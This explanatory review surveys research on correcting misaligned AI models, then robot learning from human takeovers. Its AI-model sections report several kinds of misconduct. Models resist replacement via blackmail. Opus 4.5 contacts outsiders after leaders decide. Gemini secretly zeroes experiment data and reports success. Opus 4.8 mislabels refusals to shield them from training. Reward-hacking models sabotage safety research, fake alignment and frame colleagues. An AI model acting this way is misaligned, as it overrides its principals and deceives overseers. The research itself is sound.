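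Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from chats with the same information, but a model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered more of the text also tended to answer open questions better and blackmail less, so the training did more than improve recitation. However, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained in Opus 4.5.

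OpenAI had less success with stories alone. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one copy of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs make good choices, and another copy on scenarios in which they make bad ones. The two copies differed on questions close to the stories. They scored about the same on most chat tests and on average in agentic tasks, although the copy trained on good choices did better on blackmail. OpenAI left out safety training afterwards to isolate the effect of the stories. The two companies' results don't contradict each other, because Anthropic's documents also covered a set of principles, but OpenAI's result makes it hard to believe that just any large collection of uplifting fiction would work.

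Documents and examples seem to work best together. Li and colleagues used documents explaining why an AI should not fight its own replacement, then simple conversations that followed the same principles. Agentic misalignment fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. These are open models from another company, so Anthropic's result doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to Claude. However, on Qwen3-32B, a much larger set of conversations with written reasoning eventually worked as well without the documents.

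In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, rules that the training examples never illustrate. They invented a charter with seven rules for choosing trading ships' crews. Their models read documents about all seven rules, then trained on examples that illustrated only five. The larger of two models followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. The smaller one improved only from 26% to 37%. Reading about a rule helped, but not enough to make the models follow it reliably.

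### Does the correction survive further training?

Reinforcement learning usually follows this kind of correction and could undo it. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general training. The other three had also learned from the constitution documents, and two of those had learned from further high-quality examples. All four then went through reinforcement learning in situations that test whether a model avoids harm. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better than the others, and the rate of misbehaviour kept falling.

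That is a fairly easy test of persistence, because the later training rewarded the same kind of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

Khursheed and colleagues tested what happens when later training rewards the opposite behavior. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b using documents, examples and rewards based on an invented constitution, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Without the constitution training, the model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. With it, the rate reached only 60% in the same number of steps, but after 120 steps the two rates were nearly equal.

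The earlier constitution training still affected how the model reasoned. Before 92% of its harmful answers, it produced an argument that its rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the model without that training. It had learned to give a reason for breaking its rules, but it still gave harmful answers when the reason was bad.

Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions with and without reasons for the rules, and found little difference. This is weaker evidence against teaching reasons than it sounds, because the reasons were strange. The model was supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. A model trained on better moral reasons might have resisted for longer, but the experiment gives no reason to assume so.

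A small amount of contrary training may be enough to weaken what a model learned earlier. In a simpler version of the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues first trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 choices in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with choices that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it could still recall the rules and endorsed them in conversation. The rules were invented and the models had little other safety training, so Claude's values may well be harder to dislodge. But a developer who corrects a model and then trains it on new tasks can't assume that the correction will survive, even if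 nearly all the new examples are harmless.

### New scenarios in the summer of 2026

Lynch and colleagues then designed new simulated scenarios, unrelated to the blackmail test, to look for similar faults. An AI auditor ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to say that it withdraws consent, but the project leader has decided to go ahead. In another, a founder who is closing a company wants help hiding a $35,000 payment from investors. In a third, an AI company is about to publish a misleading safety result.

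| Model | Interfered with the experiment but said so | Altered records to hide the payment | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

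No Claude model secretly sabotaged the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of its 20 runs, in one case by replacing the data the experiment needed with zeros and reporting a successful run. Claude also altered the company's records much less often than DeepSeek V4, which did it every time. But the researchers searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so the numbers are not a fair ranking. Even a model that misbehaved 10% of the time would also have about a one in eight chance of showing no misbehavior in 20 runs.

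Claude did worse in a grading experiment in which the researchers gave it records of another model refusing an instruction and asked whether that model had complied. The correct answer was always no. When they told Opus 4.8 that its "non-compliant" labels would help train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When they told it that the "compliant" labels would have that effect, the figure fell to 3.3%. With a stricter definition of compliance, it gave the right label in 92.2% of cases. Under the original definition, giving it the option to decline reduced wrong labels to 16.7%.

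All the refusals concerned AI welfare or surveillance, subjects on which Claude models often take a moral stand. Other companies' models gave far fewer wrong labels. Wrong labels still matter for correcting models, because developers often use AI graders to decide what to reward. If a grader misreports behaviour it approves of, the developer may not learn that anything needs correcting.

In one run of the third scenario, Opus 4.5 tried to email outside reviewers after the company's leaders had told it they were satisfied with the result. When the system blocked the email, Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped word a question that she posted to researchers at other companies. It had told her it would not ask her to sacrifice her career.

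Whether the blackmail correction failed here depends on what it was supposed to teach. If it was meant to teach Claude not to threaten people to save itself, these cases don't show that it failed, since Claude was mostly acting on moral objections. If it was meant to teach Claude to raise concerns openly and leave the decision to the people responsible, as in the advice about the power grid, it carried over only partly. Training that emphasises ethical reasoning might even encourage a model to act on its own moral judgement. But Opus 4 had reported wrongdoing to outsiders in simulations before Anthropic introduced these methods. Lynch and colleagues did not run the Claude 4 models through the new scenarios, so their results can't show whether the later training made such interference more or less common.

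## A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and was corrected in conversation

Chats about other people's dilemmas made Claude behave better even in tests where it had an email account. A correction made in conversation carried over much less well in an Anthropic experiment published in November 2025. The researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks and found that it had begun to misbehave in other ways too. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked with tools.

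### What came with the cheating

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues describe the experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated it with open models and set out its main stages:

1. The researchers took a model that could only predict text and trained it further on synthetic documents about a few tricks for passing a program's tests without solving the problem.
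2. They gave it some practice on records of earlier coding work.
3. They trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own production training, in which the tricks worked.

The documents were there because Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover such tricks by itself, according to Yudelson and Ivanov in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. In a second version of the experiment, the model read about the tricks in its instructions instead.

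The model learned to cheat, which on its own would be ordinary reward hacking, like the broken tool calls of Cursor's agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues then ran six tests of its wider conduct. In some they asked it questions in conversation, and in others they gave it a job and an opportunity to do harm, for example by obstructing a new monitoring system or framing a colleague. The average rate of misbehaviour across the six tests rose once the model had learned to cheat, although the documents alone had not raised it. The model cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

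Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models, all of which learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the worst of these runs, misbehaviour averaged between 4% and 6.4%. When documents replaced the instructions, the average reached 12.8%, mostly because one model framed the colleague 65% of the time. They also had to replace the graders, which had counted gibberish and confusion from smaller models as misconduct.

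Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on varied coding tasks with loopholes, but not on documents about cheating. Both learned to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Their scores on Anthropic's six tests still stayed at about zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that documents about cheating lead a model to treat it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. Without such documents, the models may have learned only a collection of tricks.

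Documents can't be essential, though. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, and included hints about the tricks in the model's instructions. Misbehaviour rose clearly only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. The effect therefore occurs in some models and with some kinds of training, but a developer can't assume that it will or won't happen in a particular case.

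### The correction in conversation

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried the usual remedy, RLHF, with prompts like those in ordinary chats. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained in some tests that involved acting with tools. At that rate, a model that had misbehaved in 40% of runs would still misbehave in 28%.

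An evaluator who tested only conversation would have concluded that the model no longer misbehaved. If the evaluator asked 1,000 questions and saw no bad answers, the usual statistical rule would give 95% confidence that the true rate of bad answers was below 0.3%. That would be correct for questions of that kind, and asking another 10,000 would make the estimate more precise, but it would not show what the model does with tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence for a general objection to testing models this way. It also points out that current safety training consists mostly of short exchanges, so it does little to discourage misconduct in long ones.

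The toy car's arithmetic shows how a correction can succeed only partly, as this one did. Suppose a policy has two features, one present in every situation and one present only when the model has tools, and a higher score means more misbehaviour. If the model learns to cheat while it has tools, both weights rise.

| Stage | General weight | Tool weight | Score in chats | Score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
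| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After learning to cheat with tools | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| After correction in chats only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After correction with tools instead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correction in chats lowers only the general weight, and it stops once the model no longer misbehaves in chats, because there is nothing left to penalise. Half the misbehaviour with tools remains. If the tool feature had the value t instead of 1, the remaining share would be t²/(1 + t²), or 69% at t = 1.5. Real networks don't have such clear-cut features, but Dubiński and colleagues propose much the same division between a general tendency to misbehave and tendencies tied to particular contexts.

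### Bad code, and a few good examples

A correction in the same year spread much further. It built on work by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Afterwards the model also lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces bad behavior in general.

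Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made a model misbehave in this way and then fine-tuned it on good answers (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). About 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The same amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%.

Wang and colleagues explain both the damage and the repair by what they call persona features. In pre-training, a model is trained on text by and about all kinds of characters, and forms internal patterns of activity that correspond to them. The researchers found one that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened it artificially in ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, those models improved. Fine-tuning on insecure code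 probably strengthens such patterns because that is an easy way to make bad code more likely, and the change then affects answers about everything else. A few good examples of almost any kind would weaken the patterns again.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening individual patterns produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models returned the rates nearly to normal. Among a million web documents, those most closely related to the patterns were stories about villains and domination.

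### Why one correction spread further

The results differ partly because the researchers tested the models in different settings. Wang and colleagues measured their correction with 44 conversational prompts, and Anthropic's chat-trained model also did well on tests of that kind. But the model Wang and colleagues retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one they retrained on secure code. They also taught a model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, although it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

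Dubiński and colleagues looked for misbehaviour that the 44 prompts might miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 good chat answers, and asked it questions with an instruction to format the reply as Python code. It gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the instruction. That is still far lower than in Betley's experiments on uncorrected models, where prompts that evoked coding raised the rate from 20% to 65%. The good chats therefore removed nearly all the misbehaviour even in a context similar to the bad training, so different tests can't be the whole explanation.

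The order of training seems to matter. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code and the good chats in one training set, a fifth of it insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding instruction and less than 0.4% of the time otherwise. A model trained on both kinds of example together can reduce its errors by learning when each is expected. When the good chats come afterwards, it can reduce its errors on them without learning to limit the bad behaviour to code.

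Anthropic's correction also came afterwards, so something else must explain why the misbehaviour with tools persisted. The most likely explanations are the strength and setting of the original training. Betley's model imitated a fixed set of examples, whereas Anthropic's was rewarded for its own successful cheating, in working conditions unlike a chat. A question with an odd formatting instruction is also much closer to the corrective chats than a long job with tools is. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time. A useful experiment would correct one copy of a cheating model with chats and another with the same number of good examples involving tools.

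*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general account of when the effects of training spread. The researchers fine-tuned 120 copies of two small models, each under one of 15 system prompts, and measured how far the new behaviour extended to other prompts. The behaviour stayed more confined to the training prompt when that prompt moved the model's internal activity further from its default character (correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other). Training under the default character changed something that all the other characters shared.

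This account fits OpenAI's result quite well but not Anthropic's. Ordinary chats presumably bring out the model's default character, so a correction made there should have spread to other situations. But Zhao and colleagues varied only the system prompt, and they acknowledge that they did not test other kinds of context. A chat and a task done with tools may differ more than any two situations they created with prompts.

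Misbehaviour can also depend on a narrower context than tool use. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report a larger Anthropic experiment, in which a model the size of Claude Opus learned to cheat in 80 production environments. In simulated tasks with an obvious grader, it did serious harm to get a high score, including attacking other organisations' computer systems. When there was no grader to satisfy, it appeared well behaved, and normal alignment tests showed little sign of the problem. Adding a few tool-based tests would therefore not have been enough either, unless they also gave the model a score to maximise.

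### Closing the loopholes

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked, and the simplest was to prevent the cheating. Without loopholes, the model never earns a reward for cheating, so it has no bad habit to extend to other situations. Jose and Stastny confirmed this with a patched version of their own tasks, after which misbehaviour stayed low.

Finding every loophole is difficult. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes in 114 collections of tasks during the training run, even though the developers had audited the tasks before it began. Some tasks had revealed the names of hidden tests, and one had left the official solution in the project's history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using a separate AI agent to look for ways to cheat. The developers patched what the agent found and repeated the process until it found nothing more. This is sensible, but the model in training may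 still find something the agent missed. Both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models found a single trick that worked on every task in a set designed to prevent that.

Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent cheating without finding the loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B to program under one system prompt, with a grader that it could fool, and added a penalty for any change in how it answered under its default prompt. The model cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers with standard training, depending on the prompt, but in at most 0.2% with the penalty, and it kept most of its gain in accuracy. The penalty is large for a cheat that the original model would hardly ever have produced, but apparently small for better programming. They tested one small model with one known loophole, so it's too early to say whether larger models would learn to cheat despite the penalty.

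### Safety training that includes tools

MacDiarmid's second remedy was to make the safety training more varied. If training rewards good conduct in every sort of situation, the model is less likely to learn to behave well only in chats. This corresponds to the last row of the toy example's table, where the correction takes place with tools and lowers both weights.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested a correction of this kind on Qwen3.5-4B. The model's tasks included getting computing jobs done with a limited allowance of outside services, where exceeding the allowance produced more work and therefore more reward. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks offered a profitable violation, the model ended up committing one in 97.9% of its attempts at one task. Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty λ from the reward whenever the record showed a violation. For the best honest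 strategy to beat the best dishonest one, the penalty must satisfy

λ > (best reward with a violation) − (best reward without one).

If breaking the rule can earn 0.9 and obeying it at most 0.6, breaking it is still worthwhile after a penalty of 0.2 but not after a penalty of 0.4.

The results carried over to 32 unseen tasks in which the rules about evidence and approval changed along the way. The model trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on reward alone. Both models did all the work. The penalty was less effective on a model that had already learned to commit violations, removing only some of them. The tasks were also built so that Shen could check every violation automatically, which few real jobs allow.

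*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. In its experiments, models learned to imitate a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to extend to new tasks. The paper's explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. For instance, deleting a file may be required in one task and disastrous in another, so a model can't just learn to avoid deleting files. More varied training tasks should help, but a developer would need to keep testing on kinds of work that the training left out.

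Safety that models learn while using tools seems to last fairly well. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes models trained to act safely in simulated multi-step tasks and then trained further to be helpful. The models kept 84% of their improvement in safety.

### Permission to cheat

The third remedy, tried by MacDiarmid and colleagues, was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) call this inoculation prompting. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out when the model is in use. One such prompt, which Jose and Stastny also used, includes the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still cheated in training, but its wider misbehaviour was 75% to 90% lower. Dubiński and colleagues report that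 Anthropic has begun to use the method in training Claude.

MacDiarmid and colleagues think that giving the model permission to cheat works by breaking an association. In the text that models learn from, people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways too, so rewarding a model for cheating also strengthens those other traits. A model that has permission is only following instructions. Betley's team had earlier found, similarly, that models trained on the same insecure code did not become generally malicious if the users in the training data asked for insecure code, for example for a security class.

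A member of the team behind the method gives a different explanation in a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*: the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training does not need to strengthen the cheating character. This is plausible because raising the probability of cheating from 10% to 99% requires widening the gap between the logits for cheating and for honest work by 6.8. If the prompt alone has already raised the probability to 90%, training only has to widen the gap by 2.4, and the weights move less.

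Riché and Warncke (2026) object in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that part of the benefit may not come from permission. If a fixed prompt is present throughout training and absent afterwards, the model can learn to associate the behaviour with that prompt, whatever its wording. Adding such a prompt to the toy policy as a third feature spreads the cheating over three weights instead of two. With the prompt removed, the score in chats is 0.33 instead of 0.5, even if the prompt was meaningless. The misbehaviour has partly moved to a context that the tests don't include, which is also what went wrong with the chat correction.

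Dubiński and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-4.1. After they inoculated the model while training it on insecure code, it behaved well without a system prompt. But harmless instructions, such as one to be a direct and honest assistant, brought some of the misbehaviour back. The problem was smaller when the training data resembled Anthropic's. In another experiment, misbehaviour under the original prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6% when the model was trained on its own answers instead of another model's. Including written reasoning also helped.

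However, permission seems to reduce misalignment more than just any fixed prompt would. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compares inoculation with placebo prompts in three models and finds that inoculation reduces emergent misalignment further. With a strong inoculation prompt, the rate of misalignment fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and some protection remained even when the prompt was present in testing.

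Replications disagree about how well inoculation prompting works. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models that learned to cheat under inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, and models trained with inoculation prompts misbehaved most on two of their tests. Mallen, who worked on the method with Wichers, notes that a prompt giving general permission was enough in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on fixed examples needed a prompt that named the particular misbehaviour. A developer can write such a specific prompt only after finding out how the model will misbehave.

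Inoculation is also a poor way to teach a model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely gave the right answer to users who made a false claim. That task requires a model to correct the mistake as well as avoid flattery.

Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model in advance, in case someone else later trained it without the right prompt. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and held to this view in debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. When documents instead linked cheating with particular ethical opinions, the model took on those opinions once it had learned to cheat.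 Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association much more easily than they can override an old one, and that a model's stated beliefs are a poor guide to how later training will change it.

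## Robots that learn from human takeovers

Anthropic corrected its cheating model in chats, but much of the misbehaviour happened while the model was working with tools. People can correct a robot in the situation where it goes wrong. A supervisor watches it work, takes the controls when it makes a mistake and shows it what to do. Engineers then train the robot on the recording. Unlike training with rewards, this doesn't require the robot to find the right action by itself first.

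### How small errors compound

Robots like these usually start with imitation learning. People operate the robot, and training makes its policy copy what they did in each situation. But good operators rarely get into difficulty, so their demonstrations contain few difficult situations. If the robot puts its gripper a centimetre too far to the left and tips a cup, and no demonstration includes a tipped cup, the policy is more likely to go wrong again. The next error then takes the robot even further from its training data.

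Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if a policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator reaches, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average in a task of T steps. Each step has a chance ε of starting a run of mistakes, which can last for up to T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100 mistakes, so it allows for a policy that was 99% accurate on the demonstrations to get every step wrong.

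That is a worst case. If one mistake ruins every later step, about 37 of the 100 steps go wrong on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which the policy recovers only if a second mistake happens to cancel the first. The paper's formula for this example gives about 29 mistakes. Both numbers are far above the one mistake a 1% error rate would suggest.

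Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects training data in the situations that the robot itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into, including the bad ones.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and go back to step 2.

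Suppose a policy makes mistakes at a rate ε in the situations it reaches by itself. Ross and colleagues proved that its total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a wrong action adds only 1 to the cost, u is 1, and with the same numbers the bound falls from 100 to 1. If the expert needs ten steps to get the robot back on course, and each adds 1 to the cost, the bound is 10. If the robot has driven off a bridge, the expert can't undo it, so u can be as large as T and the bound is 100 again.

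The comparison also assumes that ε is 1% in both cases. The situations the robot encounters may be more varied than the demonstrator's and harder to learn, so its error rate could well be higher. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists an achievable error rate in those situations as one of the assumptions behind the improved bound. DAgger may also need many rounds of training, roughly in proportion to uT.

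The most important assumption for correcting robots is that the expert always gives the right answer. The bound compares the robot's performance with the expert's, so a robot that learns perfectly from a mediocre supervisor will also be mediocre.

### Taking the controls

DAgger's third step is awkward for people because a driver must supply steering commands while the software drives, turning a wheel that has no effect on the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that people need to feel the effects of their actions to perform well. In their human-gated version, the robot acts alone until the supervisor sees it getting into trouble. The supervisor then takes over, brings it back to safety and returns control. The method adds only these recoveries to the training data.

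Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road, first in simulation and then with a real car among simulated obstacles. Each policy started from 10,000 demonstrated actions and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, measured by how often the car left the road or hit something. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, possibly because the steering no longer responded as the driver expected. They warn that their method is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly.

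The timing of a takeover also suggests that the robot had just done something wrong. Kelly and colleagues used this timing to learn when to distrust the robot. They trained several networks on the same data, used disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty, and recorded it at each takeover. They then averaged the values from the last quarter of takeovers and treated the robot's driving as suspect when uncertainty rose above that average.

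Other methods use the timing of a takeover to decide what to penalise. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes one, Expert Intervention Learning, which in training penalises the period from shortly before a takeover until shortly before the supervisor returns control. The robot therefore learns both from what the supervisor did and from what made the supervisor step in.

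But it is hard to know which action to penalize. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps. They trained a separate policy to estimate how good each action was. By that estimate, the robot's actions at the moment of takeover were about as good as those at other times. People took over when progress had stalled or reversed over a longer stretch. Penalizing the last action before a takeover would therefore usually penalize an action no worse than the rest. Cursor had the same difficulty tracing a bad result to one step of a long coding task.

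### Coaching and practice

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a summary of the robotics company's work on a model of that name, gives an example from making espresso. A robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle and later struggles to fit it into the machine. A supervisor who takes over at that point can show the robot how to finish, but the robot made its mistake earlier, when it picked up the portafilter.

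The model controls robot arms using camera images and a written instruction. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe its training in the full paper, also titled *π∗0.6*. Their method, Recap, combines demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's own successes and failures:

1. Fine-tune a general robot model on demonstrations of one task.
2. Let the robot attempt the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
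3. Train a second network, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until the robot finishes. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps.
4. Use these predictions to label the robot's actions as good or bad, and train the policy on all the actions together with their labels.

Engineers can then repeat the process from step 2. They retrain from the general model each time because continuing from the previous version could cause the policy to drift over several rounds.

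The labels depend on the *advantage*, which measures whether a stretch of work went better or worse than expected. Each step costs 1, so the value V of a situation is minus the number of steps that probably remain. For a stretch of N steps before the end of the task,

advantage = −N + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps remain, so V is −100. If it predicts 30 more steps after the robot has taken 50, the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = +20, meaning the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original prediction. If it predicts 90 more, the advantage is −40. A bad grasp can get a low score immediately if the value function has learned that such grasps usually lead to trouble later.

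Actions that score above a threshold for the task are labeled "positive", and the others "negative". The policy receives the label as part of its input, so it learns to produce both kinds of action. In use, it is always given the "positive" label so that it produces good actions. When Amin and colleagues trained on the same data with PPO, or with a method that imitates better actions more strongly, the robots completed far fewer tasks an hour.

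The table compares the model after this practice with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so a robot can raise it by failing less often or working faster.

| Task | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up by 50% over two rounds, success above 90% |
| Folding a button-up shirt, one of the hardest of 11 kinds of laundry | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
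| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | Throughput fell in the first round, then doubled in the second; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

These are large gains on long and fiddly tasks. But the company made the measurements itself, and the takeovers produced only part of the improvement. The robots folding T-shirts and shorts improved over two rounds of 300 attempts each without human corrections. For the boxes, each round had 600 attempts without an operator and 360 with takeovers.

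Amin and colleagues also tried to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position that often led to this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time, again without takeovers. It clearly passed the first test, which repeats the same situation. The result is less informative about near variants, because the shirt and its starting position were always the same.

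The robot could learn this alone because it already got the collar right sometimes. Penalties helped language models under the same condition. Takeovers matter more when the robot hardly ever gets the action right on its own. Amin and colleagues recommend them mainly for large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it would not discover. They doubt that corrections alone could fix everything, because interrupting a robot disturbs its work and even experts can't easily teach it subtle improvements such as working faster.

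*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method, tested on a fleet of 96 robots, in which the robots learn from each other's attempts without human takeovers. Operators only label the outcomes and reset the equipment.

### Hesitant, late and inconsistent supervisors

Recap labels every human correction as good, whatever the value function predicts. That is reasonable for a skilled operator moving a simple arm, but less so for a humanoid robot with many joints and fingers. In *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics division of the carmaker XPeng, operators take over such a robot through a motion-capture suit and headset. Their bodies never quite match the robot's position, so even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or spend time adjusting before they make progress.

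ROVE tested several methods on putting bread into a toaster and erasing a whiteboard. HG-DAgger, which copies everything the operator does, left the robot worse at both tasks than training on demonstrations alone, and the robot often became hesitant itself. ROVE's method separates the adjustment period from the recovery, places a large penalty at the end of the adjustment, and trains its value function to give more weight to better outcomes. Over three rounds, this method raised success from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster. It also beat Recap on average.

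Outside tests of Recap itself are still limited. *RePO-VLA* (2026) used an open-source reproduction because Recap's official code and trained models weren't available. It compared only how the two methods learn from a fixed amount of data, without Recap's repeated practice, and didn't conclude that either was better overall.

Supervisors can be inconsistent with one another even when each correction is sensible. If one approaches an object from the left and another from the right, a policy that averages the two may reach for the middle and miss the object. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people's corrections scored worse on average than human demonstrations. The robots often found a different solution from the one their supervisors had shown, such as grasping an object from the other side, and the researchers estimated that it was at least as good.

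Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion. The robot gets a small bonus for the supervisor's actions, which encourages it to try them, and the bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also pass some of the bonus back to the actions that came before the takeover. The robot could then learn to get into trouble in order to prompt a takeover, which is another case of reward hacking. To prevent this, the researchers use two value estimates. One includes the bonus, and the other leaves it out and is used to value everything that follows an action. Their method achieved success rates 10% to 50% higher than competing methods.

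The timing of a takeover also affects what the robot learns. Suppose a robot needs help with steps 40 to 60 of a task. A supervisor who takes over at step 10 records thirty steps that the robot could already do, and one who waits until step 50 misses half of the steps the robot needed to learn. In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot requests help when its internal activity differs too much from its activity during successful demonstrations. If the expert starts by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, and the robot asks sooner next time. If the expert does what the robot would have done anyway, the robot waits longer next time. On 11 simulated tasks, robots retrained this way usually succeeded more often than robots retrained on the same amount of expert data with other ways of timing the request.

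Even a prompt takeover usually starts after something has gone wrong, so the recording shows how to recover but not how to avoid the mistake. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), operators could see the robot's planned movement and step in before it happened. Training then favoured the operator's movement over the planned one. These robots made substantially fewer unnecessary recovery movements than robots trained on corrections made after the mistake.

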